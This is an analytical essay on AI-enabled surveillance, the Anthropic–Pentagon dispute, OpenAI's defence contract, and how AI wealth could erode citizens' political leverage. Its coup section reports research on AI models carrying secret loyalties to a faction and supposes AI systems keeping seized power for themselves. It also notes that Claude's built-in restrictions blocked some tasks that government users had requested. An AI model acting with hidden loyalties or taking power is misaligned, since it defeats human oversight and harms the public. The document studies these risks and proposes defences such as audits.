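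American law restricts surveillance least when agencies buy the data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. But apps also collect location data, and brokers sell it. Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) explains that the authorities can lawfully buy such data. Amodei says they can also buy records of web browsing and personal associations, and notes that intelligence agencies have acknowledged the practice raises privacy concerns.

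In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to require a warrant for such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it. Montana passed its own version for state agencies in 2025. A later amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee would stop the Pentagon from spending money on AI for domestic surveillance that "would require a warrant". That wording would miss the main problem, because officials don't need a warrant to buy the data.

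### What technology can prevent

End-to-end encryption, which Signal and WhatsApp use, turns a message into code that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read. The company can't read the message, so a government can't make the company hand over the text. Police can still break into suspects' phones, but only one at a time. Encryption therefore restores much of the protection that language models remove, because watching a million people again costs far more than watching one.

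Encryption offers incomplete protection. It doesn't hide who contacts whom, or when. AI models that find software flaws could also make breaking into phones cheap, and governments can pressure the companies that provide encryption. Early in 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to give it access to encrypted backups, and Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest backup encryption from British users.

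Encryption also can't help much with a chatbot that runs on a company's servers, because the model has to read a question to answer it. A model that runs on the user's phone avoids this problem, though it is usually weaker. For harder tasks, Apple has built servers that are supposed to delete each request after answering it and prevent even Apple's staff from seeing it.

Processing data on a device protects privacy only if the user controls what leaves the device. In 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos being uploaded to iCloud against a list of known child abuse images. Security researchers objected that a government could demand that Apple add other images to the list, and Apple dropped the plan the following year. A language model on a phone could likewise read messages before the phone encrypts them and report only the suspicious ones.

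### Anthropic's refusal

Agencies have to get language models from a supplier, so AI companies also have a chance to set limits on how agencies use them. Anthropic tried to set such limits, which led to a long dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a dispute over the terms of use. Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for new terms that would permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. One of its arguments on surveillance was that Claude might collect more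 about Americans than its user intended.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that their concerns were "understandable", but gave them until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. Otherwise he would label the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th, pointing out that Hegseth was threatening to label Anthropic a danger to national security while also treating Claude as essential to it. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he was labelling the company a supply chain risk.

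The restriction Anthropic defended was weaker than the uproar suggests. It existed only in the contract, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the company could neither enforce it technically nor see directly how the military used Claude. An official could probably have ignored it for some time, but doing so would have broken a written agreement that objectors inside the government could have cited.

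### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Hegseth's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company would not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI also opposed the label on Anthropic. Yet the contract allows "all lawful purposes", the wording Anthropic had rejected. The first version ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Axios, reports that this did not prevent the use of personal data from brokers.

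On 2 March the two sides added a clause barring the military from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The clause was an improvement because it addressed the purchased data that Amodei had complained about and that American law leaves largely unprotected.

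The clause's scope depends heavily on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". Tech Policy Press' *Five unresolved issues in OpenAI's deal with the Department of Defense* asks how they apply to Americans whose information turns up incidentally in a large set of data. This matters because the NSA has long gathered Americans' messages incidentally while targeting foreigners. The clause also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer might read it as forbidding only what is already illegal. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argues that officials have previously stretched the meaning of "technically legal" to cover sweeping surveillance.

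OpenAI does have better ways to enforce its contract's terms than Anthropic had. Its models run only in the cloud, where it can operate its own filters, and its engineers with security clearance work alongside the military. It could also end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. But the work is classified, so the public has to rely on the company and the Pentagon to report any violation, which would be difficult for both.

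The contract's exact terms are also in dispute. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a version that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, in which the Pentagon sought a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the phrase. A government lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew this hours later. OpenAI may well be right, but the government's own lawyer couldn't immediately tell which version was in force, which suggests how secretive these deals are.

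### The outcome so far

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with other suppliers for its classified networks, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection, according to the Associated Press' *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*. The Defense Department said the companies had accepted "any lawful use", according to a New York Times story in the Miami Herald. Google's contract reportedly adds that its AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance. An analysis from Fudan University points out that using several suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to enforce its own rules.

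Nvidia and Reflection also make models with open weights, which the military could run without the developer seeing how it uses them. This is a problem for Altman's view that spreading AI widely protects liberty, because doing so also gives governments models that no company can withdraw. But few people would want a handful of companies to have a permanent veto over an elected government, and Amodei himself accepts that military decisions belong to the Pentagon. Congress could settle the matter by forbidding particular uses, no matter which model an agency chooses.

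Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws, and the results conflict. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and called the national security rationale an "empty invocation". The government had kept negotiating with Anthropic after labelling it a risk, which made it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage.

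On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of the company's opinions. The judges also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once blocked tasks government users had requested. The ruling left the military and its contractors barred from using Claude.

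On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. But both lawsuits are about how the government treated a supplier, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would not stop the Pentagon from buying Americans' data and analysing it with another company's model.

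## Whether people living on AI wealth would keep political power

Rulers who could watch everybody would still need people to grow food, pay taxes and serve in the army. People can withhold these things, and they have sometimes won political rights by doing so. In April 1893 Belgian workers began a general strike after parliament refused to give all men the vote. Within about a week parliament gave every man over 25 at least one vote. If machines could have run the mines and factories, the strikers would have had much less to bargain with.

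If AI supplied the work, the tax revenue and the soldiers, a ruler would need little from the public. People would then have little power to refuse the bargain Altman warns of, and the ruler could later take away the comfort it gave them.

### A ruler's calculation

Suppose a dictator takes in $100 billion a year, $90 billion of it from taxing people's work and the rest from taxing what machines produce. His citizens demand free elections and better public services, and threaten a general strike. Giving in would cost him $30 billion a year, partly for the services and partly because an elected parliament would stop him from spending so much on himself. If he refuses, the strike will halve his revenue from people's work, and he will have to pay for extra policing:

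Cost of refusing = half the revenue from people's work + extra policing

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from people's work | $90 billion | $10 billion |
| Loss from a strike | $45 billion | $5 billion |
| Extra policing | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| Cost of refusing | $55 billion | $7 billion |
| Cost of giving in | $30 billion | $30 billion |

The dictator gives in before automation and refuses afterwards, although he has become no crueller. The cost of policing also affects when people lose their leverage. If he still has to pay $10 billion for human police, refusing becomes cheaper than giving in once people's work brings in less than $40 billion. If machines do the policing for $2 billion, refusing becomes cheaper once their work brings in less than $56 billion, which is still more than half of his revenue.

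The ruler may still keep people comfortable. Unrest would still cost him $7 billion, so it is worth spending up to that much to keep people content, and AI could make food, medicine and entertainment cheap enough to fit that budget. If AI also made the country ten times richer, he would hardly notice the expense, but he could lose control of a fortune ten times as large in a free election. Growing wealth would therefore make him more willing to provide comfort while giving him more reason to deny people power.

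The example leaves out that some rulers care about their people and that a rival within the government may want popular support. Elected politicians also lose office if they refuse what most voters want, and people can vote without having a job. The danger in a democracy is that those in power might stop honouring elections once people could not punish them for it.

### Three accounts of how people could lose power

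Three works from 2025 apply this reasoning to AI, but they differ on whether anyone has to intend the result. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence without a plot or a sudden leap in what AI can do. People influence governments and markets by voting and choosing what to buy and, less visibly, because no government or economy has ever been able to function without them. Labour has received about 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and consumers account for around 70 per cent of spending. A company that replaces its staff with AI saves money, and competitors that refuse may go out of business. Workers then have less to spend, and the company can use its larger profits to lobby against any law that would reverse the change.

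People might stay rich while losing political power. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative disempowerment" in which people live well on shares, government payments or a basic income, with low crime and good public services. Elections continue, but politicians ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. In a harsher version, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. The milder version is much closer to the bargain Altman warns about.

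Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. In it, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas in the past people have fought over new technologies and changed how they developed. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause social upheaval before the technology arrives. Kulveit and colleagues did ask whether people would notice and resist. They answered that pressure on one institution spreads to the others, so a government trying to protect workers would face companies with ever more money to influence it.

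Jedlička's objection is good, and American politics in 2026 supports it, since a senator has already proposed taking half the shares of the largest AI companies for the public. But resistance would have to come early, because strikes work against employers who still need the strikers, and the dictator in the example stopped being afraid well before people's work became worthless.

Drago and Laine, in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), put more weight on the motives of those in power. They compare AI to oil. A government that gets its money from oil has less to gain from educating its people, because it doesn't need to tax what they earn. Likewise, governments and companies that got their money from AI would have little reason to invest in anyone. Many parents would still want a human teacher for their children, for example, but nobody in power would profit from paying for the school. Drago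 and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil, because an oil state still needs workers and officials, and its oil eventually runs out.

However, AI income is less secure than oil income, which weakens the comparison. The owner of an oil field can stop exploring and still get paid for decades, whereas an AI company that stops improving its models may lose its customers within a year. Competition could also push prices so low that customers got most of the gains and the companies had little easy income. But low prices don't help someone with no income, and companies in such a race would spend their money on chips and power stations. The objection is also weaker for states than for companies, because a government could tax whichever company was ahead.

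*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about how people could use AI to seize power deliberately. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials. When hardliners tried to take over in Moscow in August 1991, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. AI systems doing the jobs of soldiers and officials might not refuse. A head of state could openly order systems that were loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into models that the army later adopted. Or a few people could have sole use of AI that was far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons. The paper recommends auditing models for secret loyalties, training them to refuse to help with coups, and giving several independent groups access to the most powerful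 systems.

A commenter on their LessWrong post argued that anyone planning such a coup would have to trust AI systems to seize power, and could hardly use people to control them at the same time. If the systems had goals of their own, they could keep the power for themselves. This risk probably makes such coups less likely than they first appear, because a careful plotter would hesitate. But it wouldn't stop a reckless one, whose attempt could turn out worse for everyone than an ordinary dictatorship.

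The risks in these accounts need different defences. Auditing AI systems for secret loyalties would not stop a ministry from replacing its staff because AI is cheaper, and a basic income would not prevent a coup. In all of these accounts, though, people are more vulnerable when nobody needs them.

### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine's argument depends on how oil money has affected politics, which political scientists have debated for a quarter of a century. In "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even allowing for differences in income. He suggested that oil revenue let their governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for stronger security forces.

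In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the claim that income from oil and minerals makes countries less democratic. They followed individual countries over time, in some cases from 1800, because comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark doesn't show what oil did to Saudi Arabia, which might have been a monarchy without it. They found that countries generally did not become less democratic as their resource income rose, and some of their results suggested that resources had helped democracy. Venezuela, for example, became a democracy in 1958 while relying largely on oil income.

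Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the pattern changed after the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies owned much of the world's oil and took a large part of the profits. Governments then nationalised it, and from about 1980 oil does seem to have helped dictators stay in power. This explanation reconciles the two sets of findings fairly well and suggests that the effect depends on who collects the money. Private companies collect most of the money from AI today. A government that took them over would look more like the oil states Ross worried about.

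Oil money improves ordinary people's lives more in some countries than in others. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar incomes from natural resources, a little over $8,000 a person per year between 1995 and 2014. In 1971, 159 of every thousand children in Oman died young, and by 2010 only 9 did. In Equatorial Guinea the figure fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers share the money when they fear a revolt. Sultan Qaboos of Oman came to power in 1970 during a rebellion, and he built clinics and schools while keeping nearly all political power until his death in 2020. His rule was something like the bargain Altman warns about, and Omani parents had good reason to prefer it to life in Equatorial Guinea. But if Qaboos shared the money because he feared rebellion, a ruler whose automated police could stop one might not share it.

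Qatar perhaps comes closest to being a country whose citizens live on other people's work. Foreigners make up well over 90 per cent of its workforce, and its citizens pay no income tax. In 2021 they elected two-thirds of an advisory council for the first time, but in a 2024 referendum about 90 per cent of voters chose to have the emir appoint all of it again. This suggests that people living on such wealth might give up political power, but the emir, an absolute monarch, had asked for that result, and Qatar was not a democracy before it became rich. Kuwait had similar wealth, and its parliament regularly questioned ministers for decades until the emir suspended it in 2024.

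Norway shows that a country can live partly on oil and stay free. It already had a stable democracy, an honest civil service and a critical press when companies found large amounts of oil there in 1969. It put much of the money into a public fund now worth roughly $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 per Norwegian, and parliament controls how much the government may spend from it. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti reported in 2019 that other countries that were already fairly democratic when they found oil have mostly stayed so.

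However, Norwegians kept working. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of the state's revenue, and the government still depends on its citizens for most of the rest. Norway is therefore good evidence that unearned wealth doesn't always ruin a democracy, but it doesn't show whether a democracy would survive if the state hardly needed its people's work.

### How much work AI has replaced so far

According to The New Atlantis, Altman predicted in a 2021 article that the price of labour would fall towards zero in many parts of the economy, and that only an equally drastic change in policy would spread the resulting wealth. On 11 March 2026 he told a conference held by the investment company BlackRock that capitalism had depended on something of a balance of power between labour and capital. He thought the balance would shift once people found it "hard in many of our current jobs to outwork a GPU",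 the kind of chip that runs AI models. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also quotes him on the solution: "I don't think anyone knows what to do."

In the same talk he said that almost every company that lays people off now blames AI, whether or not AI is the reason. Employment statistics are therefore better evidence than layoff announcements. In August 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. Part of the gap may have other causes, such as software companies hiring too many people during the pandemic. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations and found almost no effect of chatbots on pay or hours up to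 2024, but their data end before AI agents could do much on their own.

The share of income that goes to workers may be a better measure of bargaining power than the number of jobs. In American businesses outside farming it was about 54 per cent in late 2025, the lowest since the official series began in 1947. This fits Altman's remark, but much of the decline came in the 2000s, long before AI chatbots were widely used. Income and payroll taxes on individuals still bring in more than four-fifths of the federal government's revenue, and taxes on companies only about a tenth. Drago and Laine would expect those proportions to change greatly before the curse took effect.

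AI has not yet made most workers dispensable, though it may have made it harder for young people to get certain jobs. These figures can't refute an argument about much more capable systems, but they suggest that people still have most of the leverage they would lose if the argument is right, and that a strike or a tax revolt would still hurt.

### Sharing income and sharing power

OpenAI offered some answers on 6 April 2026, less than four weeks after Altman said nobody knew what to do. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's ideas as "early and exploratory" and invites others to improve them, and more than 400 responses had arrived by June. These ideas and their main rivals give people rather different things:

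| Proposal | What people would get | Who could take it away |
|---|---|---|
| Cash payments | Income | The government |
| Shares in AI companies | Income, and power if citizens control the votes | Whoever manages the shares |
| A cap on wealth | Protection from the very rich | Any government that stops enforcing it |
| Wide access to AI | A means of earning and organising | Whoever supplies the computing power |
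| A formal say over AI | Some power | Employers or officials, if the say is only advisory |

Cash is the simplest benefit to provide and the easiest to withdraw. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, faced a budget shortfall and vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, which cut each person's payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. The state's highest court ruled that he was entitled to do so. In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who promised to restore the full amount. They mostly still haven't received it, but they could make politicians compete over it, which people who received the same cheque from a dictator couldn't do.

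The plan in OpenAI's paper would make some payments a little harder for governments to withhold. According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, extra unemployment benefits and emergency cash would start automatically when signs of disruption crossed a set threshold, and stop when conditions improved. Officials would not have to approve the payments each time, although a legislature could still repeal the scheme.

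The paper also proposes a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns directly to citizens. It doesn't say where the money would come from. By the summer, this had become a political question. In June, Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, noted that President Trump wanted the public to own part of the AI companies but that no legal mechanism for this existed. In July, The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described early talks about OpenAI giving the government 5 per cent of the company. According to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI запропонувала пожертвувати 5% своїх акцій суверенному фонду добробуту США*, other AI companies would contribute similar stakes, and Congress would probably have to approve the plan. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would impose a one-time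 tax of 50 per cent, payable in shares, on every AI company it classes as systemically important.

A fund holding 5 per cent of OpenAI would be worth $42.5 billion, or about $124 for each American, if the company is valued at $850 billion. If the fund paid out 4 per cent a year, each person would get about $5. Sanders's office puts his fund at $7 trillion, which at the same rate would pay each person about $820 a year. Nobody could live on either payment, though both would grow if AI companies came to produce much of the country's income.

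Even a large stake in AI companies might not give people any power. Shares usually carry votes, and if the White House cast them, a president would gain influence over the companies while citizens received only money. The government would also profit from companies it is supposed to regulate, and Сизов reports that OpenAI made its offer partly to secure good relations with the administration. A fund would give ordinary people more power if an independent board cast the votes, legislators could question its members, and the law prevented the government from spending the capital. Norway's fund has most of these protections.

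Kaushik Basu, a former chief economist of the World Bank, argues in The Manila Times that a basic income and broad access to AI would both fall short. He fears that a few very rich people who controlled AI could push societies from democracy into authoritarian rule, and that even today's millionaires could end up in the underclass. He therefore suggests a "universal basic share", which would limit how much of the world's wealth any person or small group could hold. Of the economic proposals, this one addresses power most directly. But he doesn't say where the limit should be, and billionaires might leave a country that imposed one alone. A cap would also miss people who control AI without owning it. Altman, for example, was running OpenAI when he told the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in the company.

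Wide access to AI, which is central to Altman's case, could give people bargaining power if it let them earn a living independently. At the launch of the April proposals, recorded in OpenAI's *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI* (2026), he imagined start-ups consisting of "two or three people and a ton of GPUs". Someone with only a chatbot subscription couldn't compete with a company running a million copies of the same model. She would also need a great deal of computing power, and if she rented it from that company, she would depend on its prices and permission. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that helps people do their work instead of doing it for them, which would preserve more of their leverage. It may be hard to persuade employers to pay for such AI once full automation is cheaper.

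Some of OpenAI's less noticed proposals deal directly with power. Employees would have a formal role in deciding how their workplace uses AI. Governments would collect representative public input on how AI systems should behave, and watchdogs could use AI to search official records to find out what the government had done. Developers would check their models for "hidden loyalties" and monitor high-risk uses so that no faction inside a company could quietly use AI to gain power. These last measures closely resemble what Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommended a year earlier. A say in the workplace is worth less, because an employer that no longer needs its workers has little reason to listen to them unless the law requires it.

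Critics mostly doubted that OpenAI would work for any of this. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, quotes Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, who called OpenAI's paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism." His reason was that changes this large won't happen unless somebody fights for them politically. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, said she had heard most of the ideas in meetings there in 2023 and 2024. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought the paper was a real improvement on OpenAI's earlier ones and liked its suggestions on auditing and incident reporting. But he pointed out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was the largest donor to Leading the Future, a political group that was campaigning against Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's AI safety law.
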